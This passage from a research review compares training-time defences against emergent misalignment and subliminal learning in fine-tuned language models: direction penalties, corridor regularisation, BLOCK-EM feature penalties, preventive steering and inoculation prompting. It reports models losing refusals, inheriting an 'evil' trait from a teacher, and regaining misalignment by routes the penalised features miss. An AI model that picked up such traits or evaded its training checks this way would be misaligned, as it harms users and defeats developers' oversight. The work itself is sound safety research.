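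The researchers then extended the penalty to neighbouring layers with $r$ above one, stopping where the ratio was almost exactly one. This removed most of the displacement and restored refusals. Extending the penalty further can do harm. In the larger model, adding layers 20 to 23, most of which had ratios below one, raised harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%. The proposed explanation is that these layers adapt to the task in general, so restraining them forces the model to make larger changes in later layers. The cut-off fits both models, but each result comes from a single training run.

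Displacement is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. The model with two penalised layers was displaced further towards compliance than the model with seven, yet it gave fewer harmful answers. However, its knowledge of safety was far worse.

### What the penalised models do

Most of the harmful answers came when the model used its new habit of thinking at length. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model produced a thinking trace for 46% of the harmful requests. Of the replies with a trace, 42% were harmful, compared with 1.9% of those without. The 7-billion-parameter model produced a trace in 60% of its replies, and 39% of those were harmful, compared with 4.2% of the rest. In two-thirds of the harmful replies with a trace, the model mentioned safety or ethics in its reasoning but still gave the harmful answer.

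The penalty changed the two models in different ways. The larger one now produced a thinking trace for only 18% of harmful requests, but when it did, the answer was harmful as often as before. Most of its improvement therefore came from producing fewer thinking traces, even though the penalty was meant to leave reasoning alone.

The smaller model produced a trace every time, and only 10% of its replies were counted as harmful. But 181 of its 300 replies were repetitive loops, and 56 of these contained some harmful material, although the judge counted them as refusals. If those 56 counted as harmful, the rate would be 28.7%, so the return to 10.0% exaggerates the recovery. Zhu and colleagues give this breakdown only for models trained with the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty caused the loops. A separate coherence score, which most studies of emergent misalignment use, would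 have revealed the loops.

The result also varied irregularly with the strength of the penalty. With the same layers, the smaller model's rate of harmful answers was 7.7% at $\gamma = 0.01$, 10.3% at 0.05, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. Judging the same answers again changed the rate by at most 1.3 points, so inconsistent judging can't explain this variation. Training runs probably differ from one another by almost as much as the penalty appears to help. Testing this would require repeated runs at each setting.

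### Other models and an earlier penalty

Reasoning-induced misalignment did not appear in the other models that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned. They define it as safety getting worse while reasoning holds steady or improves. In both of its runs, Qwen2.5-14B improved on GPQA without becoming more harmful. It produced a thinking trace for only one of the 300 harmful requests, so the main cause of harm was largely absent. It is unclear why it did not learn to produce these traces, and its training settings also differed from those of the smaller models.

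Gemma 3 4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0%, but it also got worse at competition maths. Ministral 3 3B lost more than half of its GPQA score and did not become more harmful. Both models lost safety knowledge on SafetyBench, so whether to exclude them depends partly on how one defines the problem. The choice of data also mattered. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on a maths dataset without marked thinking traces, its harmful answers rose only to 12.7% and its reasoning scores fell. The researchers did not apply the penalty in any of these cases.

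There is broader evidence for a similar penalty called ProCon. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. They found their direction by comparing harmful and harmless instructions, and penalised movement along it in every layer and at every token of the reply:

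$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left| \hat{r}_\ell \cdot (h_{\theta,\ell,t} - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}) \right|\right]$$

Here $\hat{r}_\ell$ is the refusal direction in layer $\ell$. Because the formula uses the absolute value, each extra unit of displacement adds the same amount to the penalty, whereas with a squared penalty each extra unit would add more as the displacement grows.

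The table shows how often answers to six sets of harmful requests, four of them using jailbreaks, contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

| Model | No penalty | Weak penalty throughout | Strong penalty at first | Strong at first, plus safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

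Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in all of these runs. This is a better test than the Qwen2.5 experiments because the training improved the models' accuracy. Llama 2's, for instance, rose from 41.6% to 66.0% without the penalty and to 66.4% with the strong early penalty.

A strong penalty throughout training improved safety further but reduced task accuracy. Du and colleagues therefore applied it only in the early epochs, when the refusal direction changes fastest, then switched to ordinary fine-tuning. This schedule makes training longer, and the best number of early epochs varied between models.

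The results in the last column also reflect 1,000 added safety examples. In Llama 2, those examples alone reduced the rate to 35.3%, so the penalty and the data worked better together than either did separately. The experiments have no control that penalises a different direction, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to this one.

### Subliminal learning and the preference gap

Corridor regularisation is meant to prevent subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a hidden trait from its teacher's outputs. Liu and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be evil and subtly guide users towards harm, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on up to 10,000 of these lists for ten epochs, with no instruction to be evil. The student gave misaligned answers to 29.55% of open-ended questions, while the original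 model gave none.

To explain how a list of numbers can carry the trait, they define a preference gap. For a prompt $p$ and a reply $r$, it compares the reply's log probability under the biased system prompt with its average under $K$ neutral ones:

$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\mathrm{biased}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r \mid s_k, p)$$

Suppose only two replies are possible. The neutral prompt gives each a probability of 0.5, and the biased prompt gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Their gaps are about 0.18 and −0.22. The biased teacher writes the first reply more often, so the average gap in its data is $0.6 \times 0.18 - 0.4 \times 0.22$, or about 0.02. The average cannot be negative, because it equals the mean KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the neutral ones.

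A student with the same weights as the teacher would also assign these replies a higher probability under the biased prompt. Training it to produce them without that prompt pushes it towards the state the prompt would have created, but each push is small and noisy. At the start of training, the correlation between an example's gap and its immediate effect on the trait was only 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

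The gap also partly predicted behaviour. In a Qwen experiment with six groups, students trained on the three groups with the largest gaps gave misaligned answers 33 to 41% of the time. The rates were 13% and 16% for the next two groups and zero for the last. The same sorting made little difference to misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which hardly picked up the trait.

### The probe coordinate and the corridor

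The corridor limits the drift $m$, the weighted change in the log probabilities of fixed answers to probe questions. Malice had five questions, each with two acceptable and two harmful answers. The researchers ran the original model under ten system prompts, six describing a ruthless assistant and four a responsible one. For each prompt and question, they subtracted the average log probability of the acceptable answers from that of the harmful ones. They then subtracted the average result under the responsible prompts, which removes differences between the questions.

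This gave a table with ten rows and five columns. A singular value decomposition reduced it to a few main patterns that account for at least 95% of the sum of its squared entries. Within those patterns, the method took the direction from the responsible prompts to the ruthless ones and converted it into a fixed weight for every answer. Because this direction lies in the space of outputs, the method doesn't require choosing a layer.

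The corridor is the free band from $-b$ to $b$, and the full loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \max(0,\, |m| - b)^2$$

The half-width $b$ is the standard deviation of the questions' contributions to the original score, divided by the square root of the number of questions. If five contributions had a standard deviation of 0.4, $b$ would be about 0.18. A drift of 0.1 would add nothing to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.05$, as in the main runs, a drift of 1.6 would add about 0.10.

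Ordinary training produced an average drift of 1.60 along the malicious direction, and the penalty reduced it to 0.00. Misaligned answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%. Accuracy on the number task was 99.88%, compared with 99.87% without the penalty.

Although the average drift was zero, 6.45% of the answers were still misaligned, so the model must have picked up some of the trait through changes that the five questions did not detect. The result also varied considerably between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.25 points. Two of the probe questions resemble questions in the final test, which may make the penalty look more general than it is. One asks about the fastest way to earn money, and the other asks what the model would choose if it could have anything.

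The method also suppressed two traits at once. A teacher prompted to be both malicious and fond of owls produced students that gave misaligned answers 43.1% of the time and preferred owls 21.3% of the time. Adding a corridor for each trait reduced these rates to zero and 1.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty reduced the preference for owls from 17.8% to 0.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on the number task by 4.3 points, whereas Qwen had retained the task perfectly.

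### The comparison with KL

Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen students with a KL penalty of varying strength. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.55% | 99.87% | – |
| Corridor | 6.45% | 99.88% | 0.0 |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% | −0.7 |
| KL, λ = 1.0 | 20.06% | 96.36% | −3.5 |
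| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.58% | 93.38% | −6.5 |
| KL, λ = 2.0 | 9.87% | 91.11% | −8.8 |
| KL, λ = 5.0 | 3.57% | 87.55% | −12.3 |

At $\lambda = 2.0$, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 8.8 points and still left more misalignment than the corridor. It left less misalignment than the corridor only at $\lambda = 5.0$, where it lowered accuracy by 12.3 points.

The corridor's advantage in accuracy may come partly from using different data, not just from targeting a direction. The teacher's numbers are largely arbitrary, so a student that reproduces the training lists after ten epochs has mostly memorised them. The original model gives any particular list a low probability, so a KL penalty on the lists directly opposes this memorisation. The corridor does not, because it measures drift on the probe questions instead. A KL penalty on those same questions would separate the two explanations.

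Some alternatives are also stronger than a constant KL penalty. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* tests a penalty that stays at full strength for the first epoch and then fades to zero. In one set of experiments, teacher models with a favourite animal wrote solutions to school maths problems, which gave the student models a real skill to learn. Averaged over five models, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.9 with the fading penalty. Maths accuracy rose by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 22.2 with the penalty, although the penalty reduced Llama 3 8B's gain by 7.3 points.

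A penalty applied only in the first epoch also gave a better balance between maths skill and inherited preference than a constant one, while a penalty that started late did worse. This agrees with the finding that ProCon works best when it is strongest at first. Nobody has compared a fading KL penalty with the corridor on the same task, so the sweep shows only that the corridor beats a constant KL penalty on memorised numbers.

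### What the developer must know in advance

To use the Safety-Direction Penalty, a developer must expect the model to lose its refusals and be able to write examples of refusing and complying. To choose which layers to penalise, the developer must also first fine-tune a model without the penalty, measure where it changed, and train again if the first set of layers proves too small. Zhu and colleagues chose the layers using the same 300 HEx-PHI requests that they used to report the final harmfulness, so the results may overstate how well the procedure works on new requests. ProCon penalises every layer, so it doesn't require this choice.

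Corridor regularisation requires the developer to name a trait and prepare prompts that produce it and answers that express it. The developer can do this with the original model, before seeing the training data. The description of the trait doesn't have to match the teacher's exactly. The penalty worked for malice even though the probe prompts described an assistant obsessed with profit and power and the teacher's prompt described an evil AI. But a developer who doesn't suspect a trait in the teacher has no reason to write questions about it.

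Neither study tests whether the protection lasts through much longer training. With BLOCK-EM, which penalises selected features, misalignment returned after several epochs, and penalising a single direction may leave the network even more ways to become misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses a stricter alternative, persona-orthogonal fine-tuning, which projects a whole subspace out of the activations during training.

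### Resistance to movement towards safety

A squared penalty also resists changes that would make a model safer. The derivative of $d^2$ is $2d$, so the penalty pushes the activation back towards its original position whichever way it has moved.

In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning moved layers 27 to 31 towards refusal by 2.1 to 3.2, even though the model as a whole became more harmful. With the final penalty, the displacement in all five layers was between −0.1 and +0.1. The penalty might have done more harm to Gemma, where fine-tuning had more than halved the harmful answers. If that improvement came from movement along the refusal direction, a squared penalty would have opposed it.

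The corridor has the same problem outside its band, and Liu and colleagues saw an example when they trained on real code instead of numbers. The original model preferred owls 1.1% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on code from an owl-loving teacher lowered the rate to 0.4%, while the corridor left it at 1.7%. This hardly matters for owls, but if the trait were harmful, the penalty would have cancelled an accidental improvement. The developer knows the sign of this drift in advance, so they could remove the lower edge of the corridor. The researchers compared three forms of the penalty, all of them two-sided.

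## Can the penalty be aimed at the features that cause misalignment?

A penalty on a single direction covers only one way for a model to become misaligned, but Wang and colleagues found ten features in GPT-4o that contribute to misalignment. BLOCK-EM, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu presented at ICML in 2026, penalises a set of sparse autoencoder features (20 in the main experiments). Ustaomeroglu and Qu choose the features by testing whether each one can cause misaligned answers.

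Most of the experiments fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rank-16 LoRA on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice, the narrow behaviour the model is meant to keep. A public sparse autoencoder represents the output of layer 20 (of 32) with about 131,000 features.

### Choosing the features

The researchers first fine-tune the model without a penalty, which gives them a misaligned version to compare with the original. They run both models on the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used, and calculate how far the average activation $\bar{f}_k$ of each feature has shifted:

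$$\Delta_k = \bar{f}_k^{\,\mathrm{mis}} - \bar{f}_k^{\,\mathrm{orig}}$$

They keep the 250 features with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases. The weakened features matter because a model can also become misaligned by losing a good trait. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* searches GPT-4o for such features and runs steering tests on the 1,000 that weakened most after training on bad advice.

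A feature may change during fine-tuning without having any effect on misalignment, so the researchers next test the 500 candidates by steering. They add a multiple of the feature's direction $\hat{d}_k$ to the layer-20 activation of every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, s\, \hat{d}_k$$

The constant $s$ is about 14.9, the median length of an activation on 1,000 general instructions, so with $\alpha = 0.7$ the added vector is 70% as long as a typical activation.

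The researchers test each feature in two ways. In the induction test, they steer the original model in the direction the feature moved during fine-tuning, to see whether misalignment appears. In the repair test, they steer the misaligned model the opposite way, at a strength of 0.4, to see whether misalignment falls. The feature's score is the sum of the two changes. If steering raises the original model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 12% and lowers the misaligned model's rate from 40% to 28%, the feature scores 24 points. The researchers shortlist the 40 highest-scoring features that increased during fine-tuning and the 40 highest-scoring features that decreased.

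Either test alone could mislead. The induction test might pick out a feature that can make the model malicious but played no part in this fine-tuning. The repair test might pick out a feature that just disrupts the model's answers, including the harmful ones.

A fixed steering strength also doesn't suit every feature, because a strength that barely changes the output for one feature can make it incoherent for another. The researchers therefore tried strengths from 0 to 0.75 for each shortlisted feature and found the highest one at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They measured induction and repair again at that strength. For the main experiments, they kept only features that showed both effects and then took the 20 with the largest repair effect. Ranking by the sum of the two effects worked about as well.

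Researchers don't need to know what a feature represents to use this procedure, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu leave closer analysis of the features to future work. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes a similar comparison on the same Llama model. The features that grew stronger in that comparison included some for villains and for gaslighting, so BLOCK-EM's set may contain similar ones.

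### The one-sided loss

The shift $\Delta_k$ also shows which direction of change is harmful. The researchers put the features that increased during the misaligned fine-tuning in a set $K^+$ and those that decreased in a set $K^-$. They then start again from the original model and fine-tune it with the loss

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max\!\big(0,\, f_{t,k}^{\theta} - f_{t,k}^{\theta_0}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max\!\big(0,\, f_{t,k}^{\theta_0} - f_{t,k}^{\theta}\big)^2\right]$$

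Here $f_{t,k}^{\theta}$ is the strength of feature $k$ on token $t$ in the model being trained, and $f_{t,k}^{\theta_0}$ is its strength in the frozen original. The program runs both models on the same training example and passes their layer-20 activations through the sparse autoencoder. The average covers only the reply's tokens.

The next table shows when the penalty is active. The last column gives one feature's contribution on one token, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

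| Set | Strength in the original | Strength now | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K^+$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| $K^+$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $K^-$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| $K^-$ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

Fine-tuning can thus weaken a malicious feature or strengthen a helpful one without being penalised, whereas Zhu and colleagues' two-sided penalty would resist both changes. The penalty also compares the fine-tuned model with the original on the same token, so if a reply quotes a villain, the villain feature will be strong in both models and the penalty will be zero.

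The useful values of $\lambda$ are in the thousands because the differences are small and the loss squares them. If one feature rises by 0.01 on every reply token, the bracketed term equals 0.0001. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, this adds 1.3 to the loss.

The penalty is computed only on the task data, as the KL penalty usually is. This is less of a weakness here than it would be with maths problems, because wrong financial advice is more likely to activate a malicious feature. But every dataset in these experiments teaches something harmful, so the results don't show whether the penalty would interfere with a harmless task that requires large changes to the model, such as arithmetic with swapped signs.

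### Results on financial advice

Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged the answers. Garbled, off-topic or absurd answers counted as incoherent. The models rated coherent answers from 1 to 5 for severity, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as misaligned. The test used 29 prompts, none of them among the 44 used to choose the features.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the rate fell to 21%, with almost no loss of coherence and about as much bad financial advice as before. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. These figures are averages over three training runs. At high values of $\lambda$, the penalty worked better on the 44 prompts used to select the features than on the 29 new ones, so the selection was somewhat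 overfitted to those 44 prompts. Refusals remained rare, so the model wasn't avoiding misalignment by declining to answer.

Freezing the later layers prevented most of the incoherence that the penalty had caused. The weights in layers 21 to 32 can't affect activations at layer 20, so the penalty gives them no gradient and only the task loss trains them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suspected that these layers were learning to work around the penalty. When they froze them and trained only the first 20 layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its unpenalised level even at $\lambda = 50{,}000$. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. With LoRA, a developer can easily do the same by adding no adapters above the penalised layer.

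### Reusing the features on other data

If every customer's dataset needed its own search for features, a provider would have to create a misaligned model and run hundreds of steering tests before each fine-tuning job. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore took the 20 features from the financial experiment and penalised them during training on other datasets, which contained insecure code or wrong advice on health, careers, law, education or cars.

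The penalty reduced emergent misalignment in all six domains. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, the average reduction across the domains and two training runs was 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the narrow behaviour fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues chose reduced the narrow behaviour on harmful advice by about 30 to 60%, though on a different model and with different judges.

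The features also transferred in the other direction. Features found by comparing the original model with one trained on bad health advice reduced misalignment when the researchers trained on financial advice. They repeated the procedure, including the search for features, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a separate sparse autoencoder for each. Misalignment fell substantially in both models, and incoherence did not rise. The paper describes the loss of narrow behaviour in these models as insignificant in the text but moderate in the chart captions.

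The six domains are more alike than their subjects suggest, because in five of them the model gives advice. In a later study, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, the same researchers and others (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) built 12 harmful datasets by combining three topics with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. Features found on financial advice might therefore also work for legal advice, while vulnerable code is a harder test because the task is different.

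There is also evidence that advice and code can lead to misalignment by different internal routes. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) trained copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on different harmful datasets and found a misalignment direction in each. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised that model's rate to 15.28%.

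Li and colleagues also showed that format alone can change the direction. When they rewrote the medical dataset as code without changing its content, the cosine between the old and new directions in a Qwen model was only 0.46. These results concern single directions, and a set of 20 features could include some that are shared by both kinds of data. BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment on vulnerable code, but one code dataset is weak evidence that a fixed set of features would work for any data a customer might bring.

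All the main experiments also use LoRA. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA made 3.4% of its answers misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data made 0.3% misaligned. If the two methods change a model in different ways, the features chosen under one may not be the right ones to penalise under the other.

### Comparison with other methods

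Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other methods on the same six domains: the KL penalty (with coefficients from 0.01 to 1), preventive steering, inoculation prompting and test-time steering, which pushes the finished model away from the trait while it answers.

The researchers varied the strength of each method and plotted the relative reduction in misalignment against the relative change in narrow behaviour. BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment the most at similar levels of narrow behaviour. The KL penalty also reduced misalignment, but the model learned less of the task as the penalty got stronger. BLOCK-EM still did best when the researchers counted both incoherent and misaligned answers as failures.

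The comparison leaves out some of the strongest alternatives, including the KL penalty on separate alignment data that did well for Azarbal and colleagues and the selected general examples that Kaczér and colleagues mixed into the training data. Either would be simpler to use than a search for features.

A known weakness of mixing in good examples is that misalignment can survive on prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem after inoculation prompting and after further training on harmless data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not report testing BLOCK-EM for this problem. It might do better, since it restrains the features on the harmful training replies themselves, while mixing does not restrain the model on those replies. But the model might also learn to produce misaligned replies in that context through other features.

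### Do the particular features matter?

Several control experiments tested whether the reduction depends on penalising these 20 features in particular. Penalising 20 random features had no effect on misalignment, but this is a weak control. A stronger control penalised the 20 features whose activations had shifted most, without any steering tests, and it reduced misalignment much less than penalising the screened features did. This is the best evidence that the steering tests help, because it suggests that the full method does more than restrict whatever changes most.

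When the researchers kept the same 20 features but randomly swapped their assignments to $K^+$ and $K^-$, the penalty reduced misalignment much less. Direction therefore matters, although the swapped penalty is also often inactive, because a feature that tends to rise adds nothing to the loss if it is in $K^-$. Penalising only the features in $K^+$ or only those in $K^-$ was also less effective than penalising both, which supports including features that weaken.

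Misalignment fell as the researchers penalised more features, with a sharp drop at about 13. Penalising only the three features added between 10 and 13, which they suspected might be responsible, had little effect. The misalignment seems to depend on many features together, so penalising a few leaves enough others to sustain it.

Misalignment fell far less when the researchers repeated the search and the penalty at layer 32, the last in the network. The sparse autoencoder for that layer came from the base version of Llama instead of the chat version, which may partly explain the difference.

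Ustaomeroglu and Qu built 15 feature sets using different misaligned models and ranking rules, and the results depended mainly on set size and $\lambda$. Larger sets reduced misalignment more but also removed more of the narrow behaviour, and they worked best with a smaller $\lambda$. Using a large set with a large $\lambda$ could make training unstable.

A set of 42 features drawn from several models gave the best results across the six domains, but the paper reports them inconsistently. Different passages give the fall in misalignment as 95%, 97% or 98%, and the increase in the narrow behaviour as 25% or 40%. Any increase is surprising, since the penalty can only restrain training. The penalty may have made some answers more coherent, which would let the judges count more of them as bad advice. One domain could also have dominated the average of relative changes, if the ordinarily trained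 model had rarely shown the narrow behaviour there.

### The return of misalignment

All of these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two epochs on financial advice with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of the model's answers were misaligned, not far below the 40% after one epoch with no penalty.

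The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout. The 20 features had not grown stronger, so the model had become misaligned in a way the penalty didn't measure.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's malice is $m = a + 0.3\,b$, where feature $a$ has a strong effect and feature $b$ a weaker one, and the task loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)^2$, which falls as malice rises towards 1. Both features start at zero, and training changes them in small gradient steps. With no penalty, malice after training time $T$ is $1 - e^{-1.09\,T}$. If a penalty holds $a$ at zero, malice grows only through $b$ and equals $1 - e^{-0.09\,T}$.

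| Training time T | Malice, no penalty | Malice with a blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 93% |

Blocking $a$ only delays the malice, because the task loss keeps rewarding any remaining route to it. A test at $T = 3$ would wrongly suggest that the penalty had prevented three-quarters of the malice. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example matches the observed pattern, in which the penalty works at first and misalignment then gradually returns while the blocked features stay flat.

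### Three explanations

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three ways in which the model might have got around the penalty:

- The meaning of the features may have drifted during training, so that the penalty no longer restrained what it was meant to restrain.
- Layers 1 to 20 may have produced the misalignment through other features or directions at layer 20.
- Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't reach, may have recreated the misalignment from harmless activations.

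The features showed little sign of drifting. The sparse autoencoder reconstructed the layer-20 activations as accurately after extended training as before, and earlier studies had found that features often keep their function when a base model becomes a chat model. This is a fairly weak check, because only 20 of the autoencoder's 131,000 features matter here, and it can still reconstruct the activations well if a few features have changed function.

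The researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training, but misalignment still returned. The model therefore doesn't need to change these later layers to become misaligned, though they could still contribute when free to change.

The researchers then used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those of another model run on the same text. They took the model whose misalignment had returned and, for each token it generated, replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's. All later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. The patched model gave no misaligned or incoherent answers, and only 2% of its answers were refusals. The fine-tuned later layers evidently could not produce the misalignment alone, so it must have depended on something in the activations they received from layer 20.

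The patch can't show which part of the activation was responsible, because it replaces the whole vector. It discards everything the first 20 layers computed about the token being generated, probably including much of the bad financial advice. In a second experiment, the researchers patched only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time. Patching layers before the 20th reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or later layers. They regard this as weak evidence that the early layers prepare the misaligned answer while processing the prompt.

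Finally, they repeated the search for features, comparing the original model with the one whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment, with an average score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. The scores aren't fully comparable, since the second model had less misalignment to repair, but the new features clearly had some causal influence.

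Together, the tests best support the explanation that the penalty covered too little of layer 20. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions at that layer, and 20 features can span at most 20 of them. The autoencoder also has 32 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, so many features must point in similar directions. A model prevented from strengthening one feature may get nearly the same effect by strengthening several similar ones. Zhu and colleagues saw similar displacement compensation in layers outside the penalty, but here the misalignment seems to have returned within the penalised layer.

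### Penalising the new features too

If the penalty covers too few features, one remedy is to add those from the second search. Ustaomeroglu and Qu combined candidates from both searches into a set of 100 features and repeated the long training. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 features at every penalty strength and throughout training, but it did not disappear.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from finding the right features. The new set was five times as large, and the earlier experiments showed that larger sets reduce misalignment more, wherever the features come from. A set of 100 features from the first search alone would have been a useful control. If it had worked equally well, the developer could start with a large set and skip the second search.

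Repeating the search also adds work, because in each round the developer has to train until misalignment returns, run the steering tests again and start over from the original model. Developers using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can avoid this by using the published feature sets, and with a fixed set the penalty needs only one extra forward pass per example. But two rounds may not be enough, since a model trained for long enough against 100 features may still become misaligned through others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest penalising several layers at once or adjusting $\lambda$ during training, which would at least leave fewer ways for misalignment to return.

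## What happens if the bad trait is added or removed during training?

BLOCK-EM kept its chosen features from changing, but the training data still rewarded misalignment, so the model became misaligned in other ways. Preventive steering tries to remove that reward by adding the bad trait to the activations during training, so that the weights don't need to change to produce it. Inoculation prompting does something similar by telling the model to misbehave during training. Developers remove the steering or the prompt before anyone uses the model. Projection instead makes the trait unavailable during training.

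### Preventive steering

Chen and colleagues proposed preventive steering in 2025, and Kaczér and colleagues included it in their comparison of defences. They use the "evil" vector from the recipe with two system prompts. For layer $\ell$ and $N$ questions, it is

$$e_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{+}_\ell(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{-}_\ell(q_i)$$

Here $h^{+}_\ell(q_i)$ and $h^{-}_\ell(q_i)$ are the average activations for the evil and the helpful answer to question $q_i$. During fine-tuning, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations:

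$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, e_\ell$$

The main experiments use $\alpha = 5$. Computing the vector takes less than one GPU-hour, and a provider can reuse it for every customer.

A one-dimensional example shows why adding malice during training can leave less of it afterwards. Suppose the training replies are most probable when the activations contain one unit of malice. The weights supply an amount $w$, the researchers add an amount $s$, and the task loss is

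$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w - s)^2.$$

Without steering, training raises $w$ from 0 to 1. If the researchers add the steering vector with $s = 1$, the loss is already zero, so $w$ stays at 0. When they remove the vector after training, no malice remains.

A possible drawback in this example is that the narrow behaviour disappears too. If giving bad medical advice depends on that unit of malice, the model never learns to give the advice without the vector.

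### Inoculation prompting

Kaczér and colleagues replaced the model's usual system prompt during training with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." They then tested the model without this prompt.

The prompt should make harmful replies more probable before training, so training needs to change the weights less. In cross-entropy training, the upward push on the target token's score equals one minus the token's probability. If the prompt raises the probability of a harmful target token from 0.05 to 0.6, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.4.

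Nadaf found some support for this in the first training step on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A prompt that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced the push towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. A scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not finish training these models, so this doesn't show how they would have behaved in the end.

### Results on harmful data

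The table shows the results of both methods for the two Qwen2.5 models that Kaczér and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage on held-out questions from the training domain.

| Model and data | No defence | Preventive steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, insecure code | 4.01 / 51.60 | 0.08 / 51.28 | 1.92 / 53.17 |
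| 7B, legal advice | 25.29 / 22.73 | 1.00 / 3.93 | 16.46 / 18.07 |
| 7B, medical advice | 19.75 / 51.73 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 9.75 / 52.47 |
| 7B, security advice | 26.25 / 16.83 | 1.75 / 6.17 | 17.88 / 14.67 |
| 32B, insecure code | 4.18 / 56.67 | 0.04 / 46.27 | 1.63 / 54.70 |
| 32B, legal advice | 40.83 / 31.33 | 0.58 / 0.87 | 4.50 / 14.88 |
| 32B, medical advice | 35.42 / 64.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 5.79 / 44.59 |
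| 32B, security advice | 40.83 / 25.33 | 1.21 / 2.10 | 6.25 / 12.70 |

Steering cut broad misalignment by an average of 97% in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one. But the larger model lost nearly all of its narrow behaviour on the three advice datasets. After medical training, for example, it gave bad medical advice 3.20% of the time with steering, compared with 64.33% without it. The insecure-code behaviour mostly remained, perhaps because a model can write vulnerable code without relying much on a malicious character, whereas harmful advice is close to what the evil vector represents.

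The researchers chose $\alpha = 5$ on the 7-billion-parameter model and kept it for the larger one, so weaker steering might have preserved more of the larger model's narrow behaviour. In the smaller model, though, weaker steering prevented less misalignment and sometimes made answers much less coherent.

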